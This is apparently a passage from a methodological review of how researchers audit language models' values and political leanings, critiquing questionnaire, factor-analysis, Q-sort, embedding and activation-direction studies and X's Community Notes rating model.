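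Questionnaire studies have come closer to reproducing the full circle of values by giving models values to act out. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) found a convincing match with human data under one prompting strategy, which they call value anchoring. They report that the result depends on the prompt, so Didenko and colleagues treat it as a finding about models under that prompt. Yehudai and colleagues told seven models to imagine being someone who greatly values power, tradition or another of the ten values, then combined the answers into simulated populations. Every model reproduced the circle, and the results were 71 to 88 percent similar to human data.

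The prompts in that experiment contained published descriptions of Schwartz's values, so the models only had to work out what else a person with the described values would care about. They did this well, which is useful for simulating people but much less informative about the priorities a model has when nobody assigns it any. Without this method, *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) finds a circular structure in models' internal activity, and *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) finds one among values derived from models' own text.

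These results are compatible with the failures of the questionnaires. A model can learn from human writing that tradition and novelty conflict, yet favour one in a questionnaire and the other in a conversation. The circle describes how values relate to each other, but an auditor needs to know which ones the model prioritises and whether it does so consistently.

### Making models choose between values

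On an ordinary questionnaire, a model can endorse every value at once. An auditor can prevent this by making the values compete. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses scenarios in which values conflict and collects 1,440 answers from each of ten models. The method still relies on an AI coder, GPT-4o, to rate which values the answers express.

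*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a ranking method called a Q-sort, which needs no coder. Respondents sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each column holds a fixed number of statements, with eight in the top column and eight in the bottom. A habit of agreeing can't affect the result, because every respondent assigns the same set of scores.

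Thirty-five people from 22 countries completed the sort, and a factor analysis found three shared viewpoints, which the researchers named empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. The third is based on only five people, although removing any one participant hardly changed it. Twelve models each ranked the same statements 20 times, ten at each of two randomness settings.

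The models' rankings looked little like the human ones. Zheng and colleagues mapped how the statements relate to one another for people and for each model, then rotated the maps to fit as closely as possible. The best match scored 0.37, where 1 would mean identical maps. Ranking the statements consistently didn't bring a model closer to the human map. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same ranking every time and matched the human map poorly, while GPT-5.1 varied a great deal and matched it better than most.

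This comparison is uneven because the human map comes from differences between people's viewpoints, while a model's map comes from differences between its own repeated attempts. Two Qwen models gave identical rankings every time, so they had no map. Comparing each model's average ranking directly with the three human viewpoints is simpler and avoids this problem. The match was still weak, as a model's best correlation with any of the three was typically 0.14 and at most 0.33.

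A Q-sort has its own built-in assumptions. Zheng and colleagues wrote the 140 statements to cover Schwartz's values, so the list limits which values can rank highest. The fixed columns also force a respondent to rank some statements above others even when it treats them as equally important.

Wording mattered even more. When the researchers paraphrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the two wordings correlated at only 0.10 at one randomness setting and 0.30 at the other. Rankings this inconsistent can't closely match anyone else's, so the low scores may reflect the difficulty of ordering 140 statements at once as much as any difference in values.

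## Dimensions derived from models' own answers

The value frameworks in the previous section mostly come from theories about people. An auditor can instead give the same questions to many models and use statistics to find the dimensions along which their answers differ most. As with ideal points, the scoring key then comes from the data, but the auditor still makes judgements at other steps.

### From a table of answers to a named dimension

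The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each question, or item. The analyst usually standardises every column so that items with a wide spread of answers don't dominate:

z = (x − average) / standard deviation

x is one model's answer, and the average and standard deviation are taken across all the models in the table. A score of 0 therefore means that the model answered like the average model in this pool, which may be far from the average person.

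The analyst then works out how strongly each pair of items correlates across models and extracts components or factors. Factor analysis uses the first section's model of a single answer, but with several hidden dimensions instead of one:

zₘᵢ = λᵢ₁fₘ₁ + λᵢ₂fₘ₂ + … + eₘᵢ

fₘ₁ is model m's position on the first dimension, λᵢ₁ is the loading of item i on it, and eₘᵢ is whatever the dimensions don't explain.

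The choice of questions can determine which dimension appears to be the main one. Suppose an auditor asks ten questions about the economy and four about policing. Any two questions on the same subject correlate at 0.6, while questions on different subjects are uncorrelated. The first component will be economic and capture (1 + 9 × 0.6)/14, or 46 percent of the variation, while policing comes second with 20 percent. If the auditor instead asks ten questions about policing and four about the economy, policing becomes the main dimension, though the models haven't changed.

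The choice of models matters as well. These studies usually have hundreds of items and only a few dozen models, so a handful of unusual models can make two items look related. Models from one company also count as separate data points even if the company trained them in much the same way.

The analyst also has to decide how many dimensions to keep. One method is to plot the size of each component and look for an "elbow", after which the remaining components are all small. Another, parallel analysis, keeps only components larger than those found in random data. The two methods can give very different numbers of dimensions.

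The analyst can then rotate the dimensions without changing how well they jointly reproduce the answers. For example, an economic axis and a cultural axis can become one axis that runs from left on both subjects to right on both, and another that runs from left on economics and right on culture to the opposite mix. Analysts usually prefer a rotation in which each item loads mainly on one dimension, because this makes the dimensions easier to name.

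Finally, the analyst reads the items with the largest loadings and chooses a name. Nothing in the calculation tests whether the name is right.

### Do models differ mainly in claiming feelings?

*The Pinocchio Dimension* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 50 models and 45 psychological questionnaires with about 1,350 usable items. Each model answered every item with a number. Many of the questionnaires cover topics like anxiety, inner speech and personality, but the set also includes Schwartz's values, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a scale of right-wing authoritarianism.

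The researchers first reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, using its first factor, or a principal component if too few models had answered every item. They then ran a principal component analysis on the resulting table of 50 models by 45 scores. The first component captured 47.1 percent of the variation between models and the second 12.0 percent.

The 47.1 percent is a share of the variation in the 45 summary scores, and most of those scores leave out much of what the models answered. The first factor of the authoritarianism scale, for instance, accounts for only about 20 percent of the variation in its items. The two-stage analysis also gives a five-item scale of conspiracy thinking the same weight as a 100-item personality inventory. A questionnaire on coping with stress contributes almost nothing, because only two models gave usable answers and the researchers set the other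 48 scores to zero. These decisions are defensible, but different ones would have produced a different percentage.

Plisiecki and colleagues think the component reflects how far a model presents itself as having inner experience, so they named it after Pinocchio, the puppet who wants to be a real boy. Cohere's small Command R7B is at the end where models present themselves as having the most experience, and GPT-5.4 Pro is at the other.

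To check this interpretation, three psychology students rated 300 of the items on six properties without seeing the models' answers. These included how much an item concerns someone's inner life and its social desirability, meaning how favourably agreeing with it would portray a person. The researchers then tested which properties predicted an item's correlation with the component. Inner life predicted it with a regression weight of 0.23, but social desirability had a larger weight of −0.41. Models that score high on the component therefore tend to agree with statements about inner experience and, separately, with statements that would make a person look bad. One of the items most closely tied to the component, "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming", fits both descriptions. A researcher who focused on the larger weight might have named the component "willingness to admit faults".

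Together, the six properties explain only 22.1 percent of the variance in the items' correlations with the component. Some of the rest is probably noise, since models gave the same answer 70.5 percent of the time when an item was repeated with an identical prompt. But the component's name also leaves out a good deal of content. For example, the item with the highest correlation is about rarely changing one's mind when other people disagree.

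The opposite end of the component is harder to interpret. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from BIS/BAS, a questionnaire that measures how people react to rewards and threats. One of them, "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit", also seems to be about inner experience. The numbering may explain why it appears at this end, because the standard version of BIS/BAS runs from 1 ("very true for me") to 4 ("very false for me"). If the models saw that version, those that claimed the most experience also agreed with these items, and much of the contrast between the two ends is an artifact of the numbering.

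A different prompt provides better evidence that inner experience is involved. When the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human, the variance between models on a typical item fell by about 61 percent. Some drop was expected because all the models were imitating the same kind of person, but the drop was much larger for some items than for others. Ranking the items by size of drop gave moderately similar results in different halves of the pool (an average correlation of 0.58). Several of the largest drops were for items about mental imagery, empathy and attention to feelings. Other large drops don't fit as well, such as the one for an item about working until a task is finished.

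One of the largest drops in variance was for "I seek out pleasure in life", an item from the Schwartz questionnaire. Its variance was about 16 times higher when models answered as themselves. A model may therefore score low on hedonism because it denies having pleasures at all, and that score is a poor guide to how it would weigh pleasure against duty when advising a user.

The most useful result for someone auditing values is that differences in how models describe their own nature can affect scores named after human values. It is less certain that these are the main differences between models, because only 11 of the 45 questionnaires belong to the group on values and attitudes, and one of those is about talking to oneself. With more questionnaires on politics and fewer on anxiety, the first component might have been something else.

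### A questionnaire written for chatbots

Questions about nausea or romantic partners don't suit chatbots well. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements that models rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and 60 were scenarios with four possible replies. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times.

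The statements covered 12 topics, but Contreras grouped them by factor analysis rather than by topic. Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors, many of them small and hard to interpret. Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose the one with five, which kept 100 of the 240 statements. The five factors explain 31.2 percent of the variation in the answers. Contreras named them Responsiveness (adapting to the user), Deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity.

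The factors were stable. When Contreras analysed the two halves of the runs separately, the loadings scored at least 0.957 on a similarity index where 1 means identical. At least 90 of the 100 statements stayed on their original factor when any one developer's models were left out, although Verbosity changed considerably without OpenAI's four models (0.611 on the same index). None of the five factors correlated reliably with the Big Five, the standard personality traits in psychology, but 25 models are too few to rule out moderate correlations.

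Contreras then checked whether the models behave as they describe themselves. Each model replied five times to each of 20 everyday requests, such as to explain what an annual percentage rate is or how to write a Mother's Day card. 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 replies, and an ensemble of three AI judges rated all of them. No judge rated models from its own company. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

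| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges | Ceiling for self-report and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| **Average** | **0.09** | **0.13** | **0.51** | |

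The last column is there because noisy ratings would weaken even a perfect relationship. The highest correlation one can expect to observe is

r_max = √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings)

For Guardedness, the reliability of the two measures limits the correlation we could expect to observe to √(0.975 × 0.62), or 0.78. People's ratings were therefore precise enough to reveal a strong relationship with the models' self-reports, but the self-reports didn't correspond to them, even though the AI judges' ratings agreed well with people's. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated its replies as slightly more guarded than average.

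Verbosity is the partial exception. Its correlation is about 71 percent of the ceiling, but the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that described themselves as verbose also didn't write noticeably longer replies (self-described verbosity had a correlation of 0.12 with word count).

Even two forms of self-report gave different results. Models responded to general statements about themselves and picked which reply they would give in specific scenarios. Both covered the same 12 topics, but the models' ranking on the statements was unrelated to their ranking on the scenarios (an average correlation of −0.07).

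### Why the scores were reliable but not valid

By the usual standard of reliability, these scales are excellent. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently respondents answer a set of items, was at least 0.93 for all five factors. For k items with an average correlation of r, it is approximately

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This formula gives longer scales higher values. Responsiveness has 29 statements, so an average correlation of 0.3 between them is enough for an alpha of 0.93. Contreras also chose the statements because they loaded on the same factor, which makes some consistency almost certain.

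The formula for alpha includes no measure of behaviour, so any steady habit of answering that differs between models can raise alpha, even if the habit is unrelated to what the scale is named for. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, a 2020 paper by Arias and colleagues, discusses a questionnaire from Plisiecki and colleagues' collection that illustrates this in people. The questionnaire has eight statements in which the made-up word "gavagai" replaces "intelligence".

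The statements Contreras kept suggest one such habit. All 55 statements for Responsiveness and Deference raise the score when the model disagrees, and all 45 for the other factors raise it when the model agrees. A model that strongly agreed with everything would get the lowest possible scores on Responsiveness and Deference and the highest on Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity. Some pairs of statements also nearly contradict each other. For example, to get the highest Responsiveness score, a model has to reject both a statement about following instructions exactly even when another approach seems better and one about reinterpreting requests that seem unhelpful.

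Contreras acknowledges that a habit of agreeing may have made the scales look more consistent. It can't be the whole explanation, because Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity would then correlate strongly with one another, and they don't. But the three strongest correlations between factors all have the sign such a habit would produce.

The names may also fit the factors poorly. Every model scored between 1.01 and 1.98 on Deference, and Contreras concludes from this that all of them reject a deferential description of themselves. But higher scores on this scale mean more disagreement, so the models agreed, on average, with 26 mostly flattering statements, including ones about admitting errors directly and matching the length of a reply to the question. People rated something different, whether a reply "deferred to the user rather than offering its own judgment", so a low correlation between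 their ratings and the models' scores is unsurprising.

Contreras argues that the gap between self-report and behaviour can't come from borrowing human vocabulary, because these items describe chatbots. That seems right, but part of the gap may come from the names given to the factors. The Verbosity factor, whose statements about extra context and disclaimers fit its name well, also came closest to people's ratings. But models' self-descriptions on this factor didn't predict how long their replies were, so better names probably wouldn't close the gap.

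In an earlier version of the analysis, Contreras averaged the answers without reversing the statements with negative loadings, so the Guardedness scores correlated at −0.42 with the correct ones. Fixing the mistake removed an apparent match between self-reported and observed Guardedness. Errors in scoring direction can therefore occur with a key derived from data as well as with one written by hand.

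On Responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. An auditor who had checked the scale against AI judges alone would have considered it fairly valid. The correlation with the judges rose to 0.67 after Contreras adjusted for the replies' length, formatting and exclamation marks, so these features don't explain the difference. AI models may share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, and this may affect both how they describe themselves and how they judge others.

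The evidence for that is weak. The difference between the two correlations is barely significant (p = 0.042) and would not be significant after correcting for testing five factors. Contreras also couldn't rule out that a single underlying trait explains all three sets of scores, and calls the pattern suggestive. The pattern is still a good reason to check any new scale against people's ratings as well as AI judges'.

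### Value words from models' own text

An auditor can also derive dimensions without asking models to describe themselves. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) takes both the names of the values and the scores from text that models write. It adapts an old idea from psychology, that the differences people care about end up as words in their language. Psychologists used to collect such words from dictionaries and ask people to rate themselves on them, but this paper uses AI models for most of that work.

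The researchers started with a large collection of models' replies. One AI model broke the replies into short statements that reflect a value, such as the belief that art should bring joy, and another named the values behind each statement. These names, combined with words from an earlier project, gave 1,183 values. The researchers merged those with similar meanings, keeping the more frequent word, which left 123. They then generated one request for advice per value, put all 123 requests to the models under study, and had an AI model score how far the replies supported each value.

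A principal component analysis of these scores had an elbow at the fifth or sixth component. The researchers kept five because those were reliable, dropped values that didn't load clearly, and named the factors Social Responsibility, Risk-Taking, Rule-Following, Self-Competence and Rationality.

The Social Responsibility factor contains more than 40 values, including Teamwork, Honesty, Equality, Diversity, Democracy and Environmental Sustainability. A political auditor could call the same factor "progressivism", although it also includes Citizenship and Cultural Preservation. The loadings fit both names equally well, but under the second, a model that often encourages teamwork would look left-wing.

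The researchers' 693 subjects were 33 models, each given 21 different prompts. One prompt told the model only to be a helpful assistant. The other 20, most of which came from Schwartz's theory, told it to want something, such as "obeying all rules and laws" or an exciting life. About 95 percent of the rows in the table therefore describe models acting out an assigned value. Given those instructions, it is not surprising that Rule-Following and Risk-Taking appeared among the factors.

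Without the prompts, the analysis would have had only 33 rows, far too few for 123 values. But the factors may describe how models respond to instructions more than how they differ without them.

The researchers also scored the same subjects on Schwartz's ten values. These are the strongest correlations for each factor:

| Factor | Schwartz's values |
|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | Benevolence 0.65, universalism 0.41 |
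| Risk-Taking | Security −0.78, conformity −0.72, self-direction 0.60 |
| Rule-Following | Security 0.62, conformity 0.42 |
| Self-Competence | Achievement 0.66 |
| Rationality | Universalism 0.47 |

Risk-Taking looks much like a renamed version of Schwartz's contrast between openness to change and conservation. Rationality is the most distinctive factor, but its weak correlations show only that Schwartz's list has no close equivalent for words like "objectivity" and "logic", which would also be true if people had answered. The researchers attribute the weak correlations to a difference between models and people, noting that models often reason more rationally, but the correlations don't show such a difference.

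The study claims three advantages over Schwartz's values, and the evidence for each is modest. The five factors fit new data better on one index (0.68, against 0.56 for Schwartz's four groups and 0.23 for his ten values), but analysts usually want at least 0.90. On another index, where lower is better, the factors did slightly worse than both versions of Schwartz (0.12, against 0.10 and 0.11). The comparison also favoured the five factors, because the researchers had built them from half of the same measurements but sorted the value words into Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning.

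The new factors also predicted which of two models was safer 87 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for Schwartz's four groups and 74 percent for his ten values. The margins of error are between 9 and 16 points, so the ranges overlap. When the researchers trained a model toward a target set of values, the new system gave a somewhat better harmlessness score than Schwartz's did (−1.26 against −1.40) and almost the same helpfulness score (2.16 against 2.13).

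### What every model has in common

Dimensions derived from models' answers can reveal differences that a human scale misses or mislabels. A low hedonism score would look like a preference for other values without Plisiecki and colleagues' comparison of prompts. But the method can only find differences among the models in the chosen pool. Standardising an item subtracts the models' average answer, so a position that they all share disappears. If every model gives the same answer, the standard deviation is zero and the analyst has to drop the item, as Plisiecki and colleagues did with two items from a personality questionnaire.

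The position that models share may be the most important finding of a political audit. In Aldahoul and colleagues' comparison with American voters, most models had the same left-leaning score on healthcare. A dimension derived from those models alone would give healthcare very little weight, because the models barely differ on it. The most conservative model in such a pool could look right-wing and still be to the left of most voters.

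Adding people's answers to the data makes a lean shared by all the models visible again, because the models' answers then differ from the people's. But the auditor has to show that the items measure the same thing in people and models. That may be a reasonable assumption for a question about health insurance, but it is harder to defend for one about seeking pleasure. A person who denies seeking pleasure is describing a preference, while a model that denies it may only be denying that it has feelings.

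## Dimensions derived from text embeddings and internal activations

Contreras found that models' questionnaire answers can be a poor guide to what they write. An auditor can avoid questionnaires by analysing the model's replies, or its internal activity while it writes them. A program turns each reply into a list of numbers, and the auditor looks for a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a value or a political position. A person or a labelling model still has to decide what that direction means.

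### Distances and directions

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands, that represents a text. Texts that people use in similar ways get similar lists. A language model also computes such lists internally as it processes text. Researchers call these internal numbers activations and often average them over all the words of a reply. In Qwen2.5 7B, one of Alibaba's models, each list has 3,584 numbers.

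The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

To calculate x · y, you multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. |x| is the length of x. The cosine similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

To score replies on an axis, the auditor chooses a direction v and calculates v · x for each reply. This is a weighted sum, like the scoring formula in the first section, with v as the scoring key. But the individual numbers in v have no readable meaning, so nobody can object to particular items in the key the way the Washington Post's critic did.

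Two texts can have similar embeddings and still disagree. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a claim that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. Replies to unrelated requests typically had a similarity of about 0.11. Replies to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, even when they expressed different ideas, because they shared a topic and a format. Essays for and against the death penalty may likewise have similar embeddings, so an auditor can't treat the distance between embeddings as a measure of disagreement.

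### What a two-dimensional picture leaves out

To plot many embeddings, an analyst usually calculates the first two principal components and positions each text by its scores on them. The plot doesn't show variation in other directions.

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined a claim that rested partly on such a picture. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the replies formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and 12 topics. The first two components captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and it took 60 to 110 components to reach 90 percent.

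Grouping the replies using many more dimensions produced 22 to 41 clusters per topic with one method, 6 to 17 with another and 4 to 23 with a third. The number of clusters depends on the method, but none produced just two. An AI model also labelled what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the replies. A weaver appeared in 13.6 percent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. The replies were repetitive, but the picture had shown the pattern of repetition inaccurately.

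These texts were metaphors, not political answers, so the percentages don't apply to an audit of values. Two components also normally capture only a small share of the variation in sentence embeddings. But a plot of political answers with a "left" cluster and a "right" cluster could mislead in the same way, and readers can't judge the plot unless the auditor reports how much variation it leaves out.

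### Axes found in the data and axes fitted to labels

Principal component analysis finds the greatest variation in the data without using labels, and that variation may have nothing to do with values. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, had models answer the same prompt 30 times and looked for the main ways the answers differed in style. Components of the text embeddings mostly reflected length and shared vocabulary. Components of the activations did better in Qwen3.5 4B, where 72.8 percent matched a style that people had said they would like to control, compared with 38.4 percent for the embeddings. In a DeepSeek model, only 35.3 percent of the activation components matched such a style.

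An unsupervised axis comes without a label, so Mallavarapu and Gu used a Llama 3 model to name it. The model compared texts from the two ends of the axis, chose a label such as "formality" and set which end was positive.

A supervised axis is built from labelled texts. The simplest one is the average embedding of the texts labelled right-wing minus the average embedding of those labelled left-wing. The table shows this calculation for invented two-number embeddings, using the two scoring keys from the first section.

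| Text | Embedding | Key A | Key B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | (4, 2) | Left | Left |
| Limit carbon emissions | (2, 2) | Left | Left |
| Lower tariffs | (3, 5) | Right | Left |
| Ban cannabis | (1, 1) | Right | Right |

Under key A, the left average is (3, 2) and the right average is (2, 3), so the axis points along (−1, 1). Under key B, the averages are (3, 3) and (1, 1), so the axis points along (−2, −2). A new text in favour of a free-trade deal has the embedding (2, 5). Measured from the midpoint between the two averages, it scores +3 on the first axis, which is right-wing, and −6 on the second, which is left-wing. The embeddings are the same under both keys, so the difference comes only from the label on tariffs, which affects the scores even of texts that nobody labelled.

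Some methods combine the two approaches. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025), Hu, Yang and colleagues pair left-wing statements with right-wing ones and compare the model's activations for each pair. One of their techniques takes the first principal component across the pairs. The calculation uses no labels, but someone has already decided which statement in each pair is left-wing. They argue that a single axis can mix up different political concepts, so they fit several directions instead.

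### A political direction trained on Congress

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a left-right direction inside Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. They gave each model 552 prompts, each asking for a statement by a different politician, covering the 2019–21 Congress and the president. They recorded the activations of each attention head, a small component that carries information between parts of a text. For each head, they then found the direction θ that minimises

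Σ(yᵢ − θ · xᵢ)² + λ|θ|²

where xᵢ is the list of activations for politician i and yᵢ is that politician's score. The last term discourages large weights, which helps prevent the direction from fitting noise.

The scores were the first dimension of DW-NOMINATE, an ideal-point scale based on votes in Congress that runs from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). The direction therefore reflects the liberal-conservative divide in American roll-call votes. A reply about tariffs will score as conservative if the model represents it much like a statement by a politician with a conservative voting record.

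The best head in each model ranked politicians it hadn't been fitted to with a correlation of about 0.85, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the scores. Much of this probably comes from telling the parties apart. If two equally large parties don't overlap on the scale, a direction that sorted everyone into the right party but ordered each party's members at random would reach 0.75. Reaching 0.85 would then require a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party.

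Without refitting the directions, Kim and colleagues used them to predict the slant of 400 American news outlets. The predictions had correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings from the company Ad Fontes Media, so the directions don't just reflect memorised scores for individual politicians. Adding the directions to a model's activations while it wrote also made its text sound more liberal or more conservative. But the Ad Fontes ratings are another American left-right scale, so agreement with them doesn't show that the directions would suit another country. Kim and colleagues warn that the directions may not work in less polarised political systems.

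An auditor would also have trouble using the direction to find a model's own position. In a Mistral essay that described both sides of the immigration debate, the supporters' arguments registered as liberal and the opponents' as conservative. The direction responds to the viewpoint in the text, whether or not the model endorses it. Its zero point may not be politically neutral either. Across many issues, the scores hinted at a conservative skew in Mistral, but when GPT-4o rated statements that the three models wrote without steering, all three leaned liberal on average. Both results could be right because the texts were different, but an auditor would need to check the zero point separately.

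Later work can reuse the same scale. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang steers a model along directions that predict DW-NOMINATE scores, then tests how the steering affects political tasks such as detecting bias.

### Is Schwartz's circle in the model or in the labels?

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* applies the subtraction method to Schwartz's ten values. The researchers took 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations and had models reply without special instructions and with an instruction to prize a particular value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into those that expressed the value and those that didn't. Subtracting one group's average activations from the other's gave two directions per value, one from the replies with the instruction and one from the replies without it, which the researchers combined into a shared axis.

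In Qwen2.5 7B, two principal components explain 72.5 percent of the variation among the ten axes, and the values form groups that resemble Schwartz's circle. This percentage isn't comparable with the 25 to 41 percent for metaphors, which describes variation among hundreds of individual replies. The 72.5 percent describes variation among only ten points, each an average over many replies. Ten points can vary in at most nine directions, so two components would explain 22 percent even if the variation were spread equally across all nine.

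The researchers also measured how well the axes fit the theoretical circle, where 1 is a perfect match, and compared them with random directions.

| Model | Four groups: value axes | Four groups: random | Ten values: value axes | Ten values: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.707 | 0.558 | 0.294 | 0.231 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.595 | 0.532 | 0.244 | 0.239 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.643 | 0.532 | 0.254 | 0.247 |

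With only four groups to match, even random directions score above 0.5, and the margins of error overlap for all three models. With all ten values, only Qwen2.5 7B clearly beats the random directions. All three models score higher on the ten values than they did when the researchers shuffled the values' names (about 0.17), so the order isn't arbitrary.

The labels could have produced that order. The labelling prompt told GPT-4o-mini that it was an expert in Schwartz's theory and defined each value. The definitions of benevolence and universalism both mention other people's welfare, so GPT-4o-mini may well label a reply about helping others as both. If it gave two values the same labels on every reply, the subtraction would produce the same direction for both values in any model.

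The labels can shape the result even when they only partly overlap. Suppose that GPT-4o-mini labels the same replies for every value and that the model's activations are pure noise. Each direction is then a weighted sum of the same noise, with weights that depend only on the labels. With thousands of numbers in each list, the similarity between two directions will be close to the correlation between their labels:

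cos(vₛ, vₜ) ≈ corr(labelsₛ, labelsₜ)

If GPT-4o-mini's labels followed Schwartz's circle, the directions would follow it too, even in a model whose activity had nothing to do with values.

Real activations carry information, and the directions affect what models express. When directions derived from uninstructed replies were added to Qwen2.5 7B, its questionnaire score for the matching value rose by an average of 1.74 points on a six-point scale, across five languages. But this tests each direction separately and doesn't show how the ten are arranged. The evidence for the circle therefore partly presupposes it, and comparisons with random directions or shuffled names can't measure how much. A better control would keep GPT-4o-mini's labels but shuffle the activations among the replies, so that any remaining circle would come from the labels.

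A supervised direction can also capture other differences between the two sets of replies. When the researchers subtracted the direction for uninstructed replies from the one for instructed replies, the results were similar for all ten values (average similarity 0.476). They think this common part reflects compliance with instructions. An auditor who built a "tradition" axis from instructed replies would partly measure that compliance.

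### Taxonomies built from conversations

Researchers can also derive the list of values from ordinary conversations. At Anthropic, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this in *Values in the Wild*, using 700,000 conversations users had with Claude during one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that seemed to call for subjective judgement and found 3,307 distinct values in Claude's replies. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4 percent of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9 percent.

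Claude models did most of the work. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided which conversations were subjective, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet named each value in one to four words. To build the taxonomy, the researchers turned these names into embeddings and grouped similar ones, and Haiku helped to merge and name the groups. The result was 266 small groups within 26 larger ones, and five categories at the top:

| Category | Share of all value expressions |
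|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% |
| Epistemic (about knowledge and reasoning) | 22.2% |
| Social | 21.4% |
| Protective | 13.9% |
| Personal | 11.1% |

Huang and colleagues write that they identified five main domains, but they had told the program to produce five. They also chose the number of levels and rewrote group names that seemed unclear or inaccurate. The individual values do come from the conversations, at least as Claude described them.

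The definition of a value mattered even more. Under the main prompt, the labelling model counted a value whenever Claude's behaviour demonstrated it. In one test conversation, where a user asked another chatbot to shorten product titles for a shop, it listed helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. Under a stricter prompt, it counted only values that the assistant stated explicitly, excluding the politeness expected of any assistant, and found none in that conversation. Across the Claude conversations, ethical and epistemic values such as harm prevention and intellectual honesty ranked highest under the stricter prompt. Whether Claude appears mainly professional or moralistic therefore depends partly on the prompt.

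Human reviewers accepted the main prompt's output in 98.8 percent of 80 conversations. But they checked the labelling model's answers instead of coding the conversations independently, and the researchers didn't measure agreement between reviewers. The researchers also acknowledge that Claude, as the labelling model, may be inclined to see helpfulness in Claude's replies, and that when a user asks for a prayer, it is unclear whether "religious devotion" is the user's value or Claude's.

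The taxonomy records how often Claude expresses each value, but these counts don't reveal a political position. For example, both sides of an argument about taxes can appeal to fairness. To get a left-right score from the counts, an auditor would have to assign each value to a side, which would reintroduce a scoring key.

Researchers can also apply ready-made categories to free text. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compares how models describe political figures. It cites the codebook of the Manifesto Project, a political science project that sorts statements in party programmes into fixed policy categories. When researchers use categories like these, the models write the descriptions, but political scientists have already chosen the dimensions.

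### Community Notes and the missing second axis

X's Community Notes shows what can happen when a system's designers fix the number of dimensions in advance. The system predicts how a user will rate a note as

r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

where μ is a general baseline, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, iₙ is how helpful the note seems regardless of viewpoint, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single axis. The last term raises the prediction when rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. X's documentation says that it uses one axis "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add more as the data grow.

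Suppose half the raters find a note helpful (1) and half don't (0), and the split has nothing to do with left and right. A model with only a left-right axis can do no better than predict 0.5 for everyone. It would make the same prediction for a note that every rater found "somewhat helpful" (0.5). The two notes would get identical positions and helpfulness scores, even though only the first sharply divides raters. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that the system can't detect this problem from its own output.

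They found it by adding a second axis, which cut the typical error in predicting held-back ratings from 0.309 to 0.290. The share of variation each axis explained would have been a poor guide, because when they shuffled the ratings at random, a two-axis model still divided the variation equally between its axes but predicted no better than a model with no axes. An auditor can test whether a second political dimension is real in the same way, by checking whether it improves predictions of answers left out of the analysis.

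The second axis also generalizes beyond the topics used to estimate it. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions without any notes about COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings of the excluded notes. The second axis improved the predictions more than the first did. But it correlated only weakly (0.26) with the axis they had named trust in institutions, so the test is stronger evidence that a second dimension exists than that it measures trust in institutions.

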